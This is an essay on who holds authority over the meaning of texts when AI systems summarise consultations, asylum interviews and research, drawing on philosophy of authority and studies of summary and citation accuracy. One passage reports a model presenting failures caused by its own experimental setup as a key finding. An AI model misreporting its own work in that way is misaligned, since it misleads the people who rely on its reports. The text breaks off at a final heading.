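# Who Decides What the Texts Mean? Human Authority over AI-Assisted Synthesis

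## What is interpretive authority, and how does it differ from help with reading?

Interpretive authority is the standing to settle for others what a text means. A supreme court has it over statutes, many religious bodies claim it over scripture, and a planning officer has a little of it over residents' letters about a housing plan. Until recently, people did nearly all the reading for such decisions, but AI systems now do a good part of it. They turn statutes, case files, interviews or thousands of public comments into a few pages of synthesis, and the person who decides often works from those pages.

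Local planning is an ordinary example. The Royal Borough of Greenwich, in London, had three months to process 3,000 comments from 600 respondents on its local plan and prepare a revised plan. It was one of five English planning authorities that piloted PlanAI, a tool that summarises consultation responses. Britain's housing ministry describes the pilot in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026). An earlier trial in Cambridge had cut analysis time from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes.

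Suppose an officer in that position receives a two-page summary that says, "Most respondents support the new homes, though some are concerned about local services." Forty of the letters are from people who would welcome the homes if the doctors' surgery expanded first. The summary counts them as supporters, but they could as easily count as objectors, since nobody has promised to expand the surgery.

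The two pages are a synthesis, a single account of what several texts say together, which its maker produces by selecting, grouping, weighing and restating their content. Placing the forty letters on one side or the other is interpretation, which means settling what a text means where its words leave more than one defensible reading. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, note that lawyers often keep the word for cases that begin in doubt. In that sense, a letter that reads "do not build here" needs no interpretation. The view that the forty are supporters is a candidate reading, meaning an interpretation that has been proposed but not yet adopted by someone entitled to settle the matter, in this case the officer. The page states this view in half a sentence without marking it as a candidate reading, so an officer who has not opened the letters cannot tell that there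 was a choice to make.

MHCLG describes PlanAI's output as an impartial account that gives no advice or recommendations and does not weight views. The ministry also reports that some of the tool's thematic reports at first did not distinguish how many responses had raised each issue, so the model's settings had to be adjusted. An issue raised by four hundred people surely carries different weight from one raised by four, so a tool that gives no advice can still determine a good deal about how officials understand the responses.

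### Being right and being in charge

People accept someone else's reading for two different reasons. She may have epistemic authority, meaning that she is more likely than they are to be right. A historian of medieval land law has this authority because she has read the charters and her readings tend to hold up. Or she may have authority of office, meaning that she holds a recognised role, such as judge, whose readings count even when they may be mistaken.

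Philosophers make nearly the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgments give a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give a reason to act. Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive creates a duty because of who issued it and in what form, regardless of its content. The philosopher Joseph Raz adds that the directive also excludes some of the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on. So a company that loses a case may go on believing that the court misread the statute, but it still has to pay. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote of his own court in a 1953 opinion that "we are infallible only because we are final," as quoted in the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)*.

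Different people can hold the two kinds of authority, as a recent change in American law shows. For forty years, US courts deferred to an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even when the judges would have read the statute differently. The US Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts may still learn from an agency's experts, whose view can have, in an older phrase the Court repeated, "power to persuade, if lacking power to control." The Court relied mainly on a statute in which Congress had given courts the job of deciding legal questions, but it also argued from competence, saying that judges are better than agencies at resolving ambiguity.

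*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes up the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. As the paper reports it, A is an epistemic authority for a person in some domain if she correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help her reach her goals as a knower there, and if that ability comes from A's being in a much better position than hers. Authority on this account is relative to the person, so PlanAI might have it for a councillor who has seen none of the letters but lack it for an officer who has read the letters from all 600 respondents.

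Some accounts set the bar where an AI system may not reach it, because they require an authority to hold beliefs and give its reasons. Others ask only that it be better placed to supply reliable knowledge. The philosopher Hauswald, whose work *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises, argues that AI can qualify in this functional sense. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) offers a modest case: a researcher has an AI tool summarise articles she has already selected, and may treat it as a legitimate authority for that task because she understands well enough what it can and cannot do. She is better off than the planning officer. She chose the articles, and presumably has some idea of what is in them. (When a reader ought to defer is a further question, with several rival theories.)

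If PlanAI's summaries proved more faithful than officers' own over hundreds of consultations, an officer would have good reason to believe them, but the system would not hold her office, and she would still answer for the report. Janeček and Sartor want lawyers to keep the final decision on what a text means because of the "cognitive and technical inability" of current AI systems to do the job alone. They also expect the systems to make fewer errors over time, which would weaken their argument but not one based on who holds the office.

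Conversely, a system with no formal authority can in practice settle what a text means if the person who holds that authority adopts its output without checking it. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers in the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, have had a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the ministry's subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and nobody tells claimants that AI summarised their case. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, and that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary.

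The 0.3% figure comes from Open Rights Group, which is campaigning against the tool, and it does not include caseworkers who open the transcript themselves. The number who do so matters most, because the others rely on the summary's account of what the claimant said. Philosophers call a body a de facto authority when people generally obey it because they think it has the right to rule. A caseworker may rely on the summary just because she is busy, without thinking the software has any such right.

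### A scale of roles

"AI-assisted" covers very different divisions of labour. With the planning letters, a system could take any of five roles:

| Role | What the system does | What is left for the official |
|---|---|---|
| Finding passages | Lists every letter that mentions the surgery | Reading them and working out what they amount to |
| Summarising | States in two pages what the letters say together | Spotting the doubtful letters and settling them |
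| Proposing readings | Sets out the forty letters as support, as objection, or as a group of their own, with passages for each | Choosing |
| Recommending one | Puts one reading first and gives reasons | Accepting or refusing it |
| Deciding | Records a reading that takes effect with no further step | Noticing afterwards, perhaps |

Engineers have ranked automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later distinguished the functions a machine might take over, including acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) defined five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver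 or observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so even a very capable system may have to ask before each step.

These scales fit texts imperfectly, because a system can have almost no autonomy and still have a lot of influence over how texts are interpreted. In Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme, a summary would count as analysis, a stage before any decision. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user requests summaries of reports at the lowest level of autonomy, where she remains in charge throughout. Yet the officer in Greenwich could be fully in charge of the software and still get from it the view that the forty letters are supportive.

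Summarising is therefore hard to place in the table. Proposing readings leaves the official better informed about where the text is doubtful, even though it looks like a bigger role because the system interprets the doubtful parts. A summary that resolves the doubt without marking it leaves her with fewer decisions to make and less information for making them.

### What people do with the output

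The tasks in the table do not by themselves determine whether a system is helping or deciding. The same problem arose in European data protection law over credit scores. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computed scores automatically and passed them to lenders, who formally made the loan decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the fact that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores.

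EU guidelines on the same article take this view of people who merely pass results along. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes them in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles with no actual influence on the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Officers in Durham, England, kept the final say over suspects whom a tool had graded by risk of reoffending, but they frequently followed the grade. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

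The same reasoning applies to summaries of letters, although a score is different from a summary and none of these authorities was ruling on letters. If the officer drafts her report from the two pages and never opens a letter, PlanAI has decided what the forty residents meant, even though its task was only to summarise. If a judge writes down her own reading of a clause before asking a system to recommend one, so that she can see what she has missed, the system is helping her, even though its task is in the second-to-last row of the table. To place a system on the scale, we therefore need to know how people use it as well as what its specification says.

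### What a human in the loop does and does not promise

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review, change or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three older practices. In aviation, the person must prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, the person must authorise an action; and in machine learning, the person's corrections help train the system. These roles are different, so an officer who approves the summary without reading it has authorised it but done nothing to prevent harm.

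*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in every decision from an overseer, who watches a running process and can step in. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and a person who only rubber-stamps outputs does not provide it, even if every decision needs her approval. Making her a necessary link ensures only that somebody acts, not that she has read the documents, had time to read them, or could have told that something was wrong. She may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss what it failed to flag.

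*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) goes further and calls the arrangement incoherent for tasks such as document synthesis. It argues that to find an error in a fluent analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out afresh. If she already knows it, the system was redundant, and if she has to work it out, she is doing the work the system was meant to save.

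This seems too strong as a general claim about checking. A planning officer with a free afternoon could compare thirty letters with the summary's account of them and catch many misstatements. Sampling is much worse at showing that the summary has left something out or that its overall picture is inaccurate, and the officer wanted the overall picture.

The UK government's tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. If that is total staff time, they spent about a second and a half per response, so they cannot have reread them all. They also had no agreed set of correct answers to check against. When two groups of practised reviewers sorted responses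 for comparison, they agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Other governments have chosen differently. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) records a programme in which AI tools helped staff to summarise submissions, but people still read and checked every one. This leaves the final reading more fully with people but saves less time.

### From written rules to generated readings

Computers have been used in legal interpretation for about half a century, but for most of that time people did the interpreting. Janeček and Sartor describe the systems of the 1970s to the 1990s, in which experts and "knowledge engineers" wrote the law as formal rules and a program drew the conclusions. Writing these rules meant choosing between possible readings. For example, "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply" could mean that applicants need both degrees or that either is enough.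 The engineer had to type AND or OR, and that choice became the system's reading.

Vague words raised a harder problem. The standard example is a rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, "No vehicles in the park." An engineer could have the program ask the official on the spot whether a device is a vehicle. Or she could add a rule in advance that a bicycle is a vehicle, and the program would then ask only whether the device is a bicycle. The second design moves what Janeček and Sartor call the "interpretive power" from the official to the engineer. An official applying the original rule might well have let a small boy through with a small bicycle, but the program cannot do so unless somebody has written in an exception.

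Later researchers built systems that could hold conflicting readings at once. In a worked example, one argument is that "vehicle" includes bicycles because people ordinarily use the word that way. Another is that it excludes children's bicycles because the rule's purpose does not require keeping them out. The program works out which arguments survive attack by the others. The argument from purpose wins because the program starts with a ranking that makes it the stronger one.

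A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, needs no such preparation. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT about the park rule. Its answer gave several readings, each tied to a possible purpose of the rule, then said it was safest to assume that all bicycles, including children's, were banned unless explicitly allowed. Within one answer, it went from proposing readings to nearly recommending one. Nobody had written that reading into the model. In the older systems, a critic could find the line stating that a bicycle is a vehicle and ask the engineer to change it, but an LLM has no such line.

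### How an LLM produces a synthesis

In the simplest arrangement, software puts the letters and an instruction ("summarise the main views") into one long input, the prompt. The model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given everything in the prompt. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again, until the summary is complete. The words "most respondents" can therefore appear without anything having counted the letters, because they are a likely continuation given these letters and the many reports in the training data. Developers can add a count, for instance by having the system label each letter and then total the labels. The total is then exact, but it depends on the label that somebody or something chose for each of the forty conditional letters.

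Large collections may not fit into a single prompt. Some tools split the material into batches, summarise each, and then summarise the summaries, so the model produces the final text without the original letters in its prompt. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. This ties the answer to real documents and makes it easier to show provenance, the record that lets a reader trace each statement to the passages behind it. But Janeček and Sartor point out that the search has to trade speed and relevance against completeness. If the officer asks what the objectors want, and the search misses the forty letters because they contain "welcome" but never "object", the model will write its paragraph on objections without them, and the paragraph will read just as smoothly.

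## Where do interpretive choices enter an AI summary of many texts?

A search that misses forty letters changes the summary before the model starts writing. A person or the system must then decide which texts to include, what each one claims, which claims belong together, how much each should count and how to word the result. A long research report also needs citations, so the system must decide which source supports which sentence. People who summarise letters by hand make the same choices, often without noticing. An LLM that reads everything in one prompt may not make these choices in order, or even separately, but its summary still reflects all of them.

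### Which texts, and what each one claims

Suppose a council proposes to close its high street to cars and records 500 responses. That number depends on earlier choices. Perhaps staff counted a petition with 900 signatures as one response, set aside the letters that arrived a day late, and left out three letters in Polish because the software handled them badly. The typical failure at this step is omission, which is hard to catch because a reader who checks every quotation against its source will see only the letters that were included.

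Next, the system has to work out what each writer claims. A shopkeeper writes two pages about deliveries and ends, "I suppose it would be nice for the children." Software that records one position per letter has to list her as either for or against the closure. A neighbour writes that he would back the closure if the car park on Mill Lane stayed open, and the record says "backs closure". Extraction typically fails by losing a qualification like this. The loss tends to be permanent, because the later steps use the record rather than the letter.

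Research agents, which are AI systems that search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations, can add more steps between the sources and the finished report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines reports from a system in which a planner draws up a plan, researcher agents write one-page notes on what they read, and a writer agent composes the report from the plan and the notes. A sentence in the report can therefore match a note that misrepresents its source, and someone who checked the report only against the notes would miss the error. The writer also has a list of web pages that the other agents have verified, and the study's instructions to its annotators warn that a sentence may rest only on the title of one of these pages.

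### Five hundred responses

Of the 500 people who wrote to the council, 300 support the closure and 150 oppose it. The other 50 support it only if disabled drivers are exempt. One summary counts the 50 as supporters and reports that 70% support the plan (350 of 500). Another counts them with the opponents and reports that 40% object or set conditions (200 of 500). Both statements are accurate, and they add up to 110% because both include the same 50 people.

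Now give both summaries to a careful checker. She finds the letter behind every quotation and compares the words. One of the 50 wrote, "I'm all for it, as long as my husband can still park by the chemist with his disabled badge." That sentence can appear under either heading, complete with its condition, without misquoting anyone. She recounts the letters and gets 350 and 200. Both summaries pass every check she can make, so checking gives her no reason to prefer one of them. (This has consequences for when a reader should defer to a synthesis at all.)

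The question in front of the councillors could settle which figure to use. If they must vote on the plan as drafted, the 50 do not support it, and the right figure for support is 60%. If they can add the exemption, 70% may be right, but only if none of the 300 would drop their support because of it, and their letters may well not mention it. If the councillors want to know how much resistance to expect if they leave the plan unchanged, 40% is the useful number. The system cannot learn from the letters which of these the council wants to know.

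With *s* supporters, *o* opponents and *c* conditional responses out of *n*, an accurate summary can put support anywhere from *s/n* to (*s + c*)/*n*. The room for interpretation is *c/n*, the share of conditional responses, which here is ten percentage points. That may not matter much when support is above half either way. But if 240 people had supported the closure and 210 had opposed it, with the same 50 in between, support would have been 48% or 58%, and whoever sorted the 50 letters would have decided whether the plan had a majority.

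Reporting three groups, at 60%, 30% and 10%, is much better and adds only one line, but it still leaves choices about whom to group together. The 150 opponents might include drivers who think the plan goes too far and cyclists who want the side streets closed as well. "30% oppose" would then be true, but it would mislead a councillor who hoped to win them over with a weaker plan. Some of the 50 might want an exemption for a few dozen badge holders, while others want one for anybody with a resident's permit, which would undo most of the plan.

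A prose summary can hide more than a summary with numbers. "Respondents broadly welcomed the closure, while raising concerns about access" would fit these 500 letters, but it would fit equally well if nobody had opposed the plan and 50 people had mentioned parking. A checker would find no false statement in it, even though it reduces the opposition of 150 people to concerns about access.

Another difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each response. A count weights them all equally, which makes sense in a vote, but a consultation is also supposed to tell the council things it did not know. A letter from the fire brigade explaining that its engines could not turn at the new barriers might matter more than the other 499 responses, yet in a tally it is one objection, or 0.2%. Nor does anything in the texts determine how to weigh the 120 copies of a campaign group's template, or the letter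 from a disability charity with 2,000 members.

### Finding the result that matters

Tests on actual research work suggest that weighing is a weak point of current models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether models could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round it published in October. Six models received 11 tasks, including writing short research reports and designing experiments, with about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short where they had to interpret results.

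*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average when Epoch's staff graded the output against the standards they apply to each other. One failure it describes resembles the problem of the 500 letters. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% was presumably counted correctly, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted it, and a reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect the mistake.

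Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models reached the standard for employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on this work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In the research tasks, the models had trouble telling which findings were important. They tended to settle for their first attempt and to reuse existing ideas.

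The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An office that wants to save reviewers' time might well have a model check a summary that a model wrote. If the checker has the same preferences as the model that wrote the summary, it could approve "70% support" as a headline for much the same reasons the first model chose it.

The tests covered a small set of tasks from a single organisation, none of which involved summarising letters, and Epoch's staff decided what counted as a key finding. But the staff knew the work well enough to judge what mattered in it, while a councillor reading a two-page summary of 500 letters usually doesn't know the letters that well.

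### How far the wording reaches

A summary can select and weigh its material sensibly and still claim too much through its wording. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports the largest measurement of this problem. The study checked whether ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles drew broader conclusions than the originals. It covered nearly 5,000 summaries, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. For example, if a trial reported that a drug lowered blood pressure in most of its 200 patients, a summary saying that the drug lowers blood pressure would be broader.

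Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If one human summary in ten overgeneralised, this odds ratio would put the models at about 35%, or three and a half times as often, rather than the five times a reader might assume.

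In an article for Stuff (2025), the two researchers warn that prompts asking for accuracy can backfire, and they recommend models like Claude, the most accurate in their study. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* lists some limits of the study: it tried only a few kinds of prompt, it relied mostly on medical research, and experts wrote the human summaries. Human summaries written for the general public might have compared less well with the models'.

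Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as an error depends on what one thinks a summary is for. A reader who wants to know roughly what a field has been finding can do without the sample sizes, but a doctor choosing a treatment for an 80-year-old needs to know that nobody in the trial was over 65. This is a fair objection to treating every broad sentence as a mistake, but it is weaker because readers seem to disagree about what broad sentences mean. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) examined generics, which are statements about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Scientists and LLMs both often write this way, but laypeople, scientists and LLMs interpreted the statements differently.

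"Residents support the closure" is also a generic. It gives no figure that a critic could dispute. An official might read it as "more than half of those who wrote in", and a newspaper reader as "nearly everyone in the town".

### Citations that do not support the sentence

Citations protect readers from all this by letting them check the source, but only if the source supports the sentence. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Professional journalists assessed the answers for accuracy, sourcing and whether they separated fact from opinion.

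EBU (2025) reports at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. Counting minor faults, 81% of all answers had some problem, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The broadcasters are hardly neutral judges, since these products compete with them for the public's attention and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. Still, a wrong attribution is easier to establish than most faults in journalism, and sourcing problems were the most common serious fault.

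Long research reports depend more heavily on citations because they make many more claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. Software paired each sentence with its citations and checked whether each link worked. An LLM judged whether the cited page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts stated there. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Three openly available models mostly failed to produce a cited report.

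A reader who clicks on a few links will therefore nearly always find a real page on the right subject, and may stop there. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and of pages that were on topic stayed above 92% throughout. They suspect that models given more material mix up which source contained what. This is a problem for readers, because a report that draws on more searches looks better researched.

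The test was strict, and parts of its method probably lowered the scores. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention the point, or if the judge was unsure, so an unsupported sentence may well be true. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, presumably including remarks it was not meant to support. When judging topic, the LLM was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied when it judged facts, it would have missed support further down. Because all the models faced the same test, comparisons between them are more reliable than the scores themselves.

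Other tests of citations give quite different results, some of which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects. On a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search). On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks set different tasks and score them differently, which probably accounts for a good part of the gap, so these results don't show that citations got worse in a year.

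Asking for a second draft can make a report worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) had research agents revise their own reports. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and about 11 citations. After self-reflection, 68% of the reports from the agent built on Perplexity's Sonar contained no citations. Another agent, DR Tulu, stayed fairly steady. If an official has checked a report and then asks for a tidier version, she may need to check it again.

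### What newer models have improved

Some of these failures have become less common. Dead links are now rare in the leading models' reports. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU found some improvement since the BBC's first round in February 2025, although the level of errors remained high. In *AnalystBench* (2026), a test of professional reports, expert reviewers found that AI-written reports were grounded in their material and clearly separated factual description from interpretation, but fell short on clarity and numerical precision. The planning officer with the forty letters lacked that separation between description and interpretation, so this is real progress if it carries over to other kinds of text.

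Support for cited facts has no such trend. Onweller and colleagues tested three pairs of successive models, and in two of them the newer version did worse:

| Older and newer version | Links that work | Cited facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 98% and 100% | 59% and 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99% and 97% | 77% and 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 99% and 99% | 52% and 59% |

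These models all date from before mid-2026, and the test did not cover Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than earlier ones, but the newer models they tested are now several generations old. It is unclear whether the pattern has continued.

Recent evidence on how well models pick out key findings is mixed. The best models in Epoch's October round met 65% of the criteria, and Fable 5.2 met about 82% in November. That is a fast improvement if the two sets of tasks were comparable, but the difficulty with key findings persisted in the November round.

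The 50 conditional responses are different, because neither "70% support" nor "40% object or set conditions" is an error that a better model could correct. It could report the three groups without being asked, and add that the figure for support depends on whether the council would grant the exemption.

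## When should a reader defer to an AI synthesis?

A councillor reading the summary that reports 70% support for closing the high street to cars can use it as a guide to the letters and form her own view. Or she can accept its interpretation in place of the one she would have formed herself, which philosophers call deferring. People routinely defer to pharmacists, tide tables and friends who have read the lease. No councillor can read 500 letters before every vote, so to justify deferring to an AI synthesis, we need only show that she would do better by relying on it than by reading for herself in the time she has.

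### Raz's test

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities earn their standing by serving the people they direct. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two conditions. The "normal justification thesis" requires that following the authority bring a person closer to what she already has reason to do than working it out herself would. The "independence condition" requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. Even when both conditions are met, other moral considerations may count against the authority.

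Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well and has no views about the toys does better by following the rule than by looking into the question herself. If having a say on the rule were an important exercise of her autonomy, the independence condition might fail even if the ban were sensible. Where both conditions hold, the rule replaces her own reasons for and against allowing the toys.

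The test gives the councillor different results for different sentences of the same summary. If the software counts better than she does, she should accept that 90 letters mention deliveries, because she gains nothing by counting them herself. "Most residents support the closure" is harder, because with other numbers it could depend on how the 50 conditional letters are classified, and it may matter that a councillor decides that. Raz's conditions most easily fit a person managing her own affairs, but the councillor is deciding for other people. Some of them might reasonably want her to have considered their words, even if software would sort them more accurately. Raz also discusses a common criticism of his theory, that political authority needs a special bond between government and governed. Residents have such a bond with their council but not with a summarising tool.

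### From action to belief

Raz wrote about directives on what to do, but a synthesis mostly concerns what to believe. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended his test to belief. She argues that a person may take a belief on authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. Zagzebski keeps Raz's idea of replacement, so the authority's belief replaces the person's other reasons on the question rather than being added to them.

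Always deferring to the software can make a reader more accurate, even if it sounds servile. Suppose that 100 letters each allow two readings, one of them right. The software gets 90 right and a planning officer gets 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 letters on average, and the software will be right about 18 of those. The officer ends up with 80 correct if she overrules it whenever they disagree, and 90 if she always accepts its reading. To beat 90, she has to overrule it selectively and be right about more than half of the letters she picks.

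Critics of replacement think that an expert's view should count as one piece of evidence among the rest. *Epistemic Deference to AI* recommends this for AI systems in particular, because they are opaque and give few of the signs that warn us when a person is out of her depth. In the example, treating the software's view as evidence means overruling it in some cases and not others. In practice, then, the two camps disagree about whether readers can tell when to overrule it. An officer who knows the town and has read the letters might well be able to, but a councillor who has seen only the summary has little basis for deciding.

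On Zagzebski's account, an authority has beliefs, and it is doubtful that an LLM does. Hauswald's functional sense of authority avoids this problem because it doesn't require beliefs. It seems right for the practical question of when to defer, since a tide table has no beliefs either, yet a sailor who prefers her own guess to the table is making a mistake.

The reader must also have grounds for thinking the source better than herself, which is the harder requirement. Raz's theory likewise requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they can. The test may justify only acting as if the authority were legitimate, not believing that it is. People may be unable to compare the value of getting something right with the value of deciding it themselves. And what reason requires may be too vague for anyone to tell whether following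 the authority has brought them closer to it. Vagueness is the most serious of these problems for a synthesis. An officer who accepts that the forty conditional letters are supportive cannot tell whether she has done better than she would have alone, because nobody has said what would count as doing better.

### Judging by the output

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that we should judge a system by its output and ignore its method. If a program diagnoses illness reliably enough, we should use it, whether or not we want to call it intelligent. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker and folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average performers each do ten tasks, and a panel of experts scores the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the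 average performer. It doesn't have to match the best performers, because most of the people it would replace don't either.

Volokh would start with AI court interpreters and brief-writers, then have AI staff attorneys draft opinions for judges. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and the system also passed the contest, he would let it decide cases. Partners at law firms similarly review a junior lawyer's every draft for years, then make one overall judgment, promote the junior and stop checking. He accepts that AI judges would generally require changes to American constitutions and would have to publish reasons to be credible, and that hacking is a serious worry. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* quotes him asking, in effect, why anyone should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product". His premise was far-fetched in 2019 but is much less so now.

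A ministry whose analysts have checked thousands of AI summaries and changed hardly any has a reason to stop checking each one. But a low revision rate is evidence of quality only if the analysts compared the summaries with the sources. Asylum caseworkers who rarely open the transcripts will make few corrections even if the summaries are poor.

Volokh would have the panel score answers to questions of fact on correctness, using test cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later. For questions of law he would have it score persuasiveness instead, since judges disagree about which answer is correct and a single judge may find several defensible. The system would write the best opinion it could for each possible result and choose the one most likely to persuade. He responds to the worry about manipulation by arguing that the panel would be made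 up of retired judges, who have spent decades resisting trained persuaders.

Retired judges, however, can check an opinion against their knowledge of the law. If a panel that had not read the 500 letters compared "70% support" with "40% object or set conditions", its vote would mostly reflect how well each summary was written. A panel that had read them might reject both and ask for three groups. A fair comparison therefore needs people who have done the reading, at least for a sample. A council could manage this by having its staff read every letter in one consultation out of twenty and compare their account with the software's.

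Kieffaber (2026) turns the argument on textualists, who hold that judges should go by the words of a law. In a hypothetical new country in 2030, "Judge.AI" reads statutes far better than the median federal judge and tells citizens in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber argues that a textualist must welcome this, and that one who refuses is not a textualist after all. That is too quick. Someone can think that interpretation is only a matter of reading the words accurately and still care who has the office of deciding. (Whether a model's answers are evidence of what legal words mean is a separate dispute.)

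### What a track record can show

Volokh turned to persuasion because legal questions often lack an agreed answer. Letters from living people are easier to check than a Victorian statute, because the writers are still there to ask. The officer can ring ten of the forty residents and ask whether they would still want the homes if the surgery stayed as it is. If the software recorded them as supporters and eight say no, she has learned something about its error rate. But the residents cannot tell her whether the high-street headline should be 70% or 40%, because that depends on what the council is asking.

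The cases where we can check a system's answers tend to be the easy ones. This limits Volokh's sensible point that if a system matches people on those cases, we have no reason to trust it less than people where the truth is unknown. Suppose that 560 of 600 letters are as plain as "do not build here" and the other forty set a condition. A system that reads every plain letter correctly and every conditional one wrongly scores 93%. An officer who relied on this figure would confidently defer to the system on the forty letters it misreads. To be useful to her, the record has to report results for the doubtful letters separately.

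A test of an AI system needs something to compare the system with. In the test of the government's Consult tool, experienced reviewers agreed with each other only 55% of the time. When people differ that much, a good result can show that the system's readings fall within the range of competent human readings. That would be a reason to think the system no worse than another analyst, and perhaps to use it when no analyst is free, but it would not settle which reading in that range is right.

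### Does it matter that the system does not understand?

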